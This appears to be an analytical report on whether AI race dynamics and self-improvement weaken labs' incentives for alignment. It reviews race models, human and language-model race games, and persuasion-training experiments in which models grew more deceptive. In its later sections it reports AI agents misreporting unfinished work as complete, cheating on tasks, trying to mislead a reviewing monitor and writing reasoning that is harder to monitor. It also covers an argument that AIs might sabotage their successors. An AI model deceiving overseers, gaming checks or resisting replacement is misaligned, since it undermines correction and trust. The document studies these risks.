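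They also describe a case in which a state would race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

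Their argument applies less well to companies. A lab trying to dominate a market wouldn't normally expect its competitors to bomb its data centres. The lab would still risk losing control of its AI, but much of what makes racing self-defeating for states would be missing.

### Waiting to learn from a rival's release

Firms can hold back without an agreement if they expect to learn from each other. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. An unsafe system costs its owner money, but the owner can withdraw it. If the first firm to release turns out to have a safe system, it keeps a larger share of the market.

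Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, with a 30 percent chance that both are unsafe. The firms value both periods equally. A safe system earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 3. A monopolist that releases without testing therefore loses 0.2 on average in the first period.

If testing finds every fault and the first firm to release would later keep 60 percent of the market, both firms test first. If the first firm would keep 80 percent, both release immediately, although they would earn more in total if both waited. If tests catch only half of unsafe systems and the first firm would keep 60 percent, one firm releases and the other waits to see what happens, because the rival's experience is more informative than a test of its own.

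Similar technology can therefore encourage firms to wait or to hurry. Waiting becomes more attractive because a rival's release is more informative. Hurrying becomes more attractive because both systems are more likely to be safe, and an early lead is worth more if they are. If testing is perfect, the firms have nothing to learn from each other, so only the incentive to hurry remains. The model doesn't cover a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry, since no firm would remain to learn from it.

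### What decides between racing and stopping

The same lab could race or stop depending on how dangerous it thinks the race is. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the upper figure from the surveys that Gan cites, is a hazard of about 0.07 a year if spread evenly over an 18-month takeoff period. Gan's 75 percent is a hazard of about 0.92. A lab whose profits would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year from further scaling would continue at the lower hazard whatever its rivals did, but at the higher one it would stop if they stopped. Executives who say they would slow down if others did are describing the higher-hazard case, though they lose little by saying so.

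A lab risks more by holding back when the loser's payoff is lower. It can afford to stop if it would keep a good business in second place, but not if it expects to lose everything. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop to protect existing profits, so a lab that is losing money and can become profitable only by winning has much less reason to stop. Revenue from customers could therefore restrain a lab even when customers no longer had much direct influence over its decisions.

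Harsher competition doesn't always favour racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping becomes easier to sustain if each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. An endless race does that damage for as long as it runs, whereas a firm that stops first suffers it only until its rival notices and stops too. This result depends on the rival being willing to stop, which the suicide-region model rules out.

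Some signs of that willingness are easier for a lab to observe than others. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that foreign governments could see, but acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make the project harder to detect. It might be fairly easy to observe that a lab had shut down its largest training run, but it would be much harder to tell whether it had also stopped using its best internal model to look for better training methods.

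## Experiments with competing people and competing language models

In the theoretical models, whether a lab races or stops depends heavily on how it expects its rivals to respond. Two recent experiments put first people and then language models into the same simple AI race to see how the players responded to their rivals. Other researchers have trained language models to win over customers or voters, then checked whether the models became less honest.

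### The rules of the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

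In each round, the companies shared 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a safe move cost 1 point. Two safe companies therefore earned 1 point each, and two unsafe companies earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Most of the points were in the final prize, which gave 100 to the company that had taken the most steps, or 50 each in a tie.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced their own risk of a setback, but a loser faced none and kept its earnings from the rounds.

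These rules give the following average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both are always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| This player is unsafe once, the other never | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| This player is never unsafe, the other is once | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

At the lowest risk level, players face little dilemma because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At the higher levels, both players lose heavily if they race all the way, but a single unsafe move against a careful rival wins the whole prize at fairly low risk. A careful player therefore has good reason to worry about what the other will do.

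### How people played

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at the 90 percent risk level than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They later added a 10 percent level. People were more reckless at that level in a simple comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for participants' backgrounds and the pairing of players. The researchers also tested the risk levels on different dates and with different groups of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the sample at the lowest level and 23 percent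 at the middle one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the size of the risk mattered. People's choices in a separate gamble, which measured their taste for risk, also did not predict how they played.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high, which would mean a probability of about 66 percent for a player who would otherwise be unsafe 45 percent of the time. This fits the idea that a lab skips precautions because its rival does, and also suggests that restraint can spread between players. The researchers caution that the association may not be causal, because the rival's last move may itself be a response to the player's own earlier moves.

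The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is less secure. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to make them anyway. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a firmer test would randomly give some players a head start.

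### How language models played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose the unsafe move. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
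| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which made unsafe choices in 22 percent of its first five moves, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33 percent. Opus 5 was unsafe on almost every move at the lowest risk level and on almost none at the highest. Two players who could make a binding deal would make the same choices, since racing together yields slightly more at 10 percent risk and far less at 90 percent. But a model playing its own copy may reach such an outcome more easily than two rival labs would.

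GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but for different reasons. In Pham and colleagues' statistical model for predicting each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent. People also varied far more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while just three accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games.

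Instructions affected most models much more than the risk level did. The prompt described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab that let a model make such decisions could therefore get nearly any level of caution by changing a sentence, whatever its competitors were doing.

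It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game altered the model's choices when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. Language models are poor stand-ins for executives because their choices can depend on details of wording like these.

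### Races with three to five players

Only the two smallest OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played the version for larger groups. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither became steadily more unsafe as rivals were added, contrary to what one would expect from the race models.

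However, this is a poor test of that prediction because the number of players also changes the payoff from safe development. The group still shares 4 points a round, so if everyone is safe, each player earns a third of a point in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a group of five. Safe development therefore becomes unprofitable in larger groups, even without considering the prize.

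Without added instructions about risk, both models were unsafe more often when they were last than when they led. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading, but for GPT-5.4-nano the rates were only slightly different, at about 87 and 84 percent. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, GPT-5-nano was instead unsafe most often when it led. Here too, earlier unsafe moves may have put it in the lead.

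### What the race game leaves out

In this game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. A careful loser keeps its earnings even if its rival is ruined, so a rival's recklessness threatens only a company's chance at the prize. The game therefore can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster like the one Fudenberg and Koh model.

Neither experiment varies the size of the prize, which is central to the claim about self-improvement and to the contest in Gan's model. The prize is always 100 points, while nine rounds of safe play against a safe rival earn 9. Winning is therefore worth far more than ordinary income from the start, and the experiments can't show how large a prize must be before it outweighs that income in players' choices. Once five rounds have passed, the chance that the race will end after any given round also stays at 20 percent, so the experiments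 don't compare a group that expects the finish soon with one that expects it much later.

Older experiments with contests offer some indirect evidence that a larger prize would make labs less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when the winner got a larger share of the rewards, or when they had little chance of winning. But those contests did not involve a technology that might destroy the prize for everyone.

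The game also has no customers who value safety. An unsafe move earns more than a safe one in every round, even before counting the prize, but the full claim starts from a market where alignment pays. A closer test would let safe moves earn more from customers, then raise the prize in steps to see when players stopped choosing safe moves.

The stakes were also small. Participants received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and the prize was worth another £2. An executive has far more to lose, but also has advisers, months to decide and perhaps a personal commitment to winning. It is hard to say whether these differences would make a real lab more or less careful. The human experiment is most useful as evidence that competitors watch each other and respond, which the race models assume.

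### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a different pressure, in which an audience's choices shape the model itself. They used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

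For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Another language model played twenty customers with different personal backgrounds, who each commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The trained model then competed with the untrained model on new products, and a third language model checked the pitches for false claims. The election and social media tasks worked the same way.

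The results of the second version were as follows. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had brought no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
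| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The increases look larger in the paper's abstract, which gives them as relative changes. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and the version with the 14 percent rise gained 5.9 points. With 1,024 products in the test, that 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches.

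Qwen's social media posts showed the largest increase, which is harder to dismiss. The number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Some of the false claims were small errors, such as giving the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. A sales pitch for a watch case contained a falsehood more useful to the seller, the invented claim that the case was made of soft silicone.

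It is less clear that the audience rewarded dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. A change in averages can't show whether the false claims won people over. They could be a side effect of training a model to write more vivid or specific copy.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 18 percent on average. Populist campaign language also increased. But false claims in the election task did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. Part of the original result therefore depends on how the researchers described the audience.

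Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. But they judged only the text, so they had no chance to buy a watch case advertised as silicone, find that it wasn't and ask for a refund. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication in ways that their simulated audience could not.

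### Stronger effects, and some exceptions

A later experiment found a much larger effect when persuasion was the only goal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up. When the juror began 10 percent convinced of guilt, training the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's final confidence from 59 to 96 percent. The model's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

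Logical argument, an honest tactic, was also associated with a more convinced juror, but the training rewarded any tactic that worked. When Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest and coercive tactics, the smaller model used 57 percent fewer of them and still became more persuasive. However, its effect on the juror grew by only 27 percent, compared with about 76 percent in the original training, which used a slightly different prompt. The difference is a small, measured example of an alignment tax.

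*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had language models bid against each other for contracts, then review the result and rewrite their own instructions. The client could not check any bidder's claims. GPT-5 was not told to deceive. After one revision, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 percent. When the researchers steered the models towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract in the original set. But the auditor counted more separate false claims per session than before, so this is doubtful evidence that honesty helps a bidder win.

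Other results are less alarming. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), models already deceived in 51 percent of cases when their incentives favoured it, and training that rewarded business results did not clearly raise that rate. Adding honesty training to this reward lowered the rate to 40 percent. Differences in the amount of training may partly explain why these results differ from those of the persuasion experiments.

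Penalties for sellers can also help. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated sellers under financial pressure, with either reputations alone or reputations plus warrants, which guarantee a seller's claims. Dishonest sellers generally took a smaller share of profits with warrants, but the warrants lost most of their effect in a price war.

### Labs' choices and buyers' choices

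The race games are about what a developer does when a rival may win first, while the audience experiments are about what kind of model a developer gets by training on people's choices, whether or not anyone is racing. The pressure El and Zou describe would exist in an ordinary market with no prospect of self-improvement, and the sellers who gave in to it would be trying to please their customers.

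This complicates the claim that self-improvement reverses a healthy incentive. If buyers can't tell a true statement from an invented one, the market may already favour the less honest model, and a race would have little healthy incentive to reverse. A firm buying a coding model can detect false claims more easily, because it can run the tests that the model reported passing.

A lab can run them too, but much of what its research models report is harder to check than a test result. If the lab trained those models on which reports its own staff found convincing, its researchers would become the audience the models learn to persuade. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims, including their own, as they learned to persuade. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting such claims but hardly reduced their use of dishonest and coercive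 tactics.

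## What alignment is worth to customers and to a lab's own research

A persuasive but dishonest model can fool both paying customers and a lab's own researchers. A customer who acts on a false report may ship a broken product and can then change supplier, whereas a lab may build the error into its next model. A lab that relies on AI to do its research therefore seems to have more reason than any customer to want AI it can trust. This is one of the main objections to the claim that self-improvement reverses the incentive for alignment.

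### Why labs began training models on human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use, because it tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that began largely as alignment research, made them far more useful. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, to models of similar size without that training. In one comparison, people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

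In 2022 Anthropic found that its alignment training made large models more capable but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay that quotes this finding, argues that the leading labs all adopted training on human feedback because they needed it to compete, and probably not because they feared a catastrophe.

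This history is good evidence that some alignment work earns money, which the claim requires. It is weaker evidence that customers pay for alignment itself, because raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness together. One reader replied to the essay that the models would probably have been at least as capable if a lab had told its raters to reward only helpful answers. Customers often complain when a model refuses a request, so training models to refuse may have reduced sales while the rest of the training increased them by more.

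### What buyers can see

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) explains why a company might build safe AI even if it cared only about profit. Customers avoid products that harm them, courts can award damages, and regulators can impose penalties. Competition may still lead companies to invest too little in safety, especially if customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, if the harm falls on people who never bought the product, or if being first is worth more than any penalty. All three conditions could hold for a model that a lab uses internally to design its successor.

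Customers punish some faults they can see, though not always immediately. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. People may enjoy a flattering answer but object once they notice that every answer is flattering. Complaints led to a quick withdrawal in this case, but flattery is much easier to recognise than an invented research result.

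By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising alignment alongside capability. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists alignment scores next to those for coding and science. On a test of unsafe behaviour while operating a computer, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4 percent, against 22 percent for OpenAI's previous model and 9.5 percent for the best Claude model in the comparison. In another test, which gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, the previous model, run without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

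A company would have little reason to publish such scores if it thought buyers didn't care. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the scores don't show what buyers would pay for. The business customers it quotes mostly praise the model's speed, efficiency and quality of work. The closest any of them comes to praising alignment is when Harvey, a legal software company, says that Astra points out unsupported assumptions. A better test of demand would offer businesses two equally capable models, one more aligned than the other, at different prices.

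OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, at least in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Few buyers would notice this change themselves, and those who compare behaviour scores would see a clear improvement. But researchers have lost some of the evidence they need to understand why the model behaved well.

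Other drawbacks are easy for customers to notice. OpenAI warns that its extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A customer whose task stops halfway has a reason to prefer a less cautious competitor.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds.

- A performance tax makes the model worse at some task. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power needed to make up the loss. A model that always needs two attempts to match the results its unaligned version gets in one has a tax of 100 percent.
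- A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI later cut this to about three months by reusing code and data.

Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance loss from alignment might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because businesses can easily switch between models. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the rivals. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

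The performance tax matters less when a lab uses a model for its own alignment research. Suppose this research would normally cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model. If using the only model the lab trusts makes the research eleven times as expensive, it would still cost only 11 percent as much as developing the next model, which could be a reasonable price for research the lab can rely on. Leike warns, however, that the costs could compound if each generation of models carries a higher tax than the last.

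A delay is harder to absorb. If alignment research cannot keep up with capabilities, someone has to slow capabilities down, which Leike calls a very difficult coordination problem. The alignment taxes a lab cares about therefore change as it approaches self-improvement. A lab that no longer depends on sales may accept alignment work that needs a lot of computing power, as Gan's labs could by taking chips from customers, but still refuse work that delays it by a month.

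### Whether alignment can pay for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods make a model more capable, so even a lab indifferent to safety would adopt them. A related idea, the "alignment windfall", is work that should help align very powerful AI and also raises a company's profits within about a year. For instance, a firm that sells research software might break each task into small steps that a person can check. Its customers would get more accurate answers, and the same method could make more powerful systems easier to supervise. Companies can only pursue windfalls they know about, so publicising them might change what companies do without any new law.

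Readers of the essay raised two objections that bear directly on the race between labs. One is that alignment work can be profitable and still earn a lab less than other work would. Suppose $10m spent on alignment brings in $12m, while the same sum spent on coding ability would bring in $20m. The alignment work makes a profit of $2m, which is $8m less than the coding work would have made. The essay's reply is that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve a particular capability. This is possible, but it needs to be shown case by case.

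The other objection is that alignment work could help a lab on average but hold it back where alignment matters most. It might make most models more useful while the easiest way to build extremely powerful AI remained dangerous. Training on human feedback made chatbots more pleasant and more profitable, but people could rate only the answers they saw. A lab could therefore benefit from all the alignment work its customers would pay for and still face a large disadvantage if it did the alignment work that self-improvement needs.

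### What recent experiments measure

Much of the recent research on the tax concerns reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025), which named the problem, found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training then restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method meant to avoid this loss, formally defines the tax as *R*₀ − *R* when that is positive and zero otherwise, where *R*₀ and *R* are the model's reasoning scores before and after safety training. This definition therefore rules out a negative tax, even when safety training improves reasoning.

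Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the safety tax on a 7-billion-parameter model. They suspected that much of the damage came from training the model on safety examples written by other models or people. So they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training, and compared results across three sets of examples. Before safety training, the model answered 57.8 percent of reasoning questions correctly and had an average safety score of 38.3 percent.

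| Safety examples | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The tax fell from 17–39 percentage points to 9–16, with little loss of safety. Xie and colleagues also found that training on as few as ten examples could teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Much of the original tax therefore came from a crude method. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that better methods still usually leave a slight loss of general performance.

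These figures are a poor guide to how much performance a frontier lab would lose through alignment training. The model is small, and Anthropic's 2022 results suggest that training that hurts performance in small models can improve it in larger ones. The safety scores also mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they leave out much of what a research lab would value in an aligned model, such as honest reporting.

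### A lab that relies on its own models

A lab gains nothing from AI researchers that cheat, oversell their results or sabotage experiments. If it bases its next training run on a finding they made up, it wastes chips and time. Even a lab that cared only about finishing first would want to remove these faults, so self-improvement might strengthen the incentive for alignment.

How much a lab gains from fixing a fault depends on how much the fault slows its research. Suppose a lab has 18 months of research left at its current pace, and false test reports waste a tenth of that time. Removing the fault would stop all other work for a month but save 1.8 months, so the lab would finish 0.8 months sooner. In general, a one-month repair speeds the lab up only if the fault wastes more than 1/*n* of its remaining time, where *n* is the number of months left. That threshold is 5.6 percent with 18 months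 left and 33 percent with three months left.

A lab that cared only about when it finished would therefore tolerate worse faults as it neared the end, which is also when most of the hazard occurs in Gan's main scenario. It would fix milder faults if it could do so without stopping its research, or if it expected to keep using the model's successors afterwards. But it would have no reason to fix a fault that wastes no time, however dangerous the fault is.

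### Faults that appear on difficult work

Some faults in current models waste time. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience of using AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long and difficult tasks. The agents often stopped early, presented unfinished work as complete and played down problems. One ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, despite receiving error messages showing that the script had failed.

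Another agent had to merge several approaches to a problem and explain how they differed. One approach got better scores by cheating. The agent recognised the cheating when the researcher asked about it, but had not clearly pointed it out earlier, so the researcher wasted time improving a combination that included the cheat. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

These observations come from one researcher, who acknowledges pushing the models close to their limits on work that was hard to check. Typical customers would see these faults less often. The researcher thinks the models follow habits that training rewarded, and sees no sign of deliberate sabotage. Separate reviewing agents helped, but the first agent's misleading account sometimes persuaded them too. Prompts and reviews designed for particular faults largely solved one problem and about half solved another.

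The essay predicts that labs will fix much of this. Its author gives a 70 percent chance that, within a year, the faults will be greatly reduced on comparable work, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45 percent chance that they will be almost gone. OpenAI's later scores for Astra fit this prediction, since a fault that appeared in nearly half of the earlier model's attempts had disappeared from the test by the next launch. But the author expects similar misalignment to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it, and doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix it there.

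### Using AI to repair AI

If AI can also do alignment research, the month of repairs might shrink to a few days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this ability on ten faults, including deception, flattery and claims that a given source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

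For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the computing power for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time would cost $1,200.

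The comparison favours the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. In another part of the study, closer to what a lab would need, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

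This supports the view that automation can make alignment cheaper as well as speeding up the race. But the agents had clear scores to improve. The study excluded methods that significantly worsened a model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, so smaller losses, or losses in other skills, could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability when a fault appears only after days of independent work, because each experiment would take much longer.

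The monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals, for example by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method the study reported. A lab could tolerate cheating in 2.4 percent of proposals if it caught nearly every case, but the monitors can't measure how many cases they missed.

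### Judging which safety research is worth doing

The hardest part of alignment research to automate may be choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given clear preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although they were among the strongest models at general agent work.

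With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so it is unclear whether even Fable 5 did better than guessing. The researchers also had a chance to discuss and revise their judgements. The test measures agreement with their opinions, not whether the proposed research would have succeeded.

Disagreement among the experts may matter more. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement between researchers at only 53 percent before any discussion. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77 percent when the test kept only pairs with a large difference in score. A lab can't train a model to judge safety research simply by rewarding the right answers if its own experts don't agree on what those are.

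### Faults that a hurried lab may leave alone

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research could mislead a lab even if none of its models did so deliberately. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and quickly see whether a change worked. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal about the real danger.

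Errors in that judgement may survive because training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, which leaves mainly the mistakes they tend to miss. Individual results can also be correct and still add up to a false conclusion. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of the same model design the tests, since copies share training and probably blind spots too.

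Suppose that, of the about fifty results the coding model invents in ten thousand experiments, 45 concern how to make the next model more capable and five concern whether it is safe. The lab will discover most of the 45 when later experiments that rely on them fail. Until then they will waste chips and time, so the lab has a strong reason to find out why the model invented them. The five safety results may not delay the lab at all, and a false report that the next model passed a safety test even saves the time the lab would have spent dealing with a failure.

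The repair might cover all fifty, depending on how the lab makes it. Redwood Research describes several possibilities. If a lab pays for careful grading of capability work that is fairly easy to verify, its models may become honest about that work without improving much on safety research. If it finds a general method that makes models try hard even on work that nobody can grade, most of the problem might disappear, as long as the models aren't deliberately deceiving the lab.

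Fixing visible faults could also favour models that are better at hiding them. Redwood Research notes that companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. Such methods could produce honest models, or models that exploit flaws in their training and then behave well wherever the company is likely to look. Customers and hurried engineers might be equally happy with either kind.

The objection therefore defeats the broadest version of the claim, that a racing lab would want AI that is less aligned in every respect. Such a lab would probably work harder to remove faults that spoil its experiments than it ever did under pressure from customers. But its need for useful research gives it much less reason to look for faults that will appear only in a more powerful successor. To do that, it would have to care about the danger itself, and as Gan's model shows, a competing lab bears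 only part of that danger.

### Whether an AI would help to build its successor

AI systems themselves might also refuse to take part in self-improvement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI with its own goals would have the same reason as people to be wary of a more capable successor. Peter Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that developers have rewarded for making paper clips. It may learn to value bending metal, because that was how it earned the reward. A better successor might find that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The first AI would see the successor as a powerful rival for the same metal, even though both had the same official goal.

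Whether such an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, building a better AI, and aligning that AI with its own goals. Salib thinks this is also their order of difficulty. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to align a much more capable one. If so, a system with roughly human abilities would recognise the danger before it could remove it, and would not improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib suggests that several such systems might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, by adding bugs to code or producing misleading research results.

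If this is right, misaligned AI could seriously handicap a lab in a race. A lab whose models secretly resisted replacement might lose months to failures it couldn't explain, which would give it a strong commercial reason to work on alignment. But the argument applies only to systems that have stable goals and understand how a successor might threaten them. Salib acknowledges that people could use narrower systems that lack this understanding to improve AI. The faults Redwood Research describes look more like bad habits than resistance to replacement.

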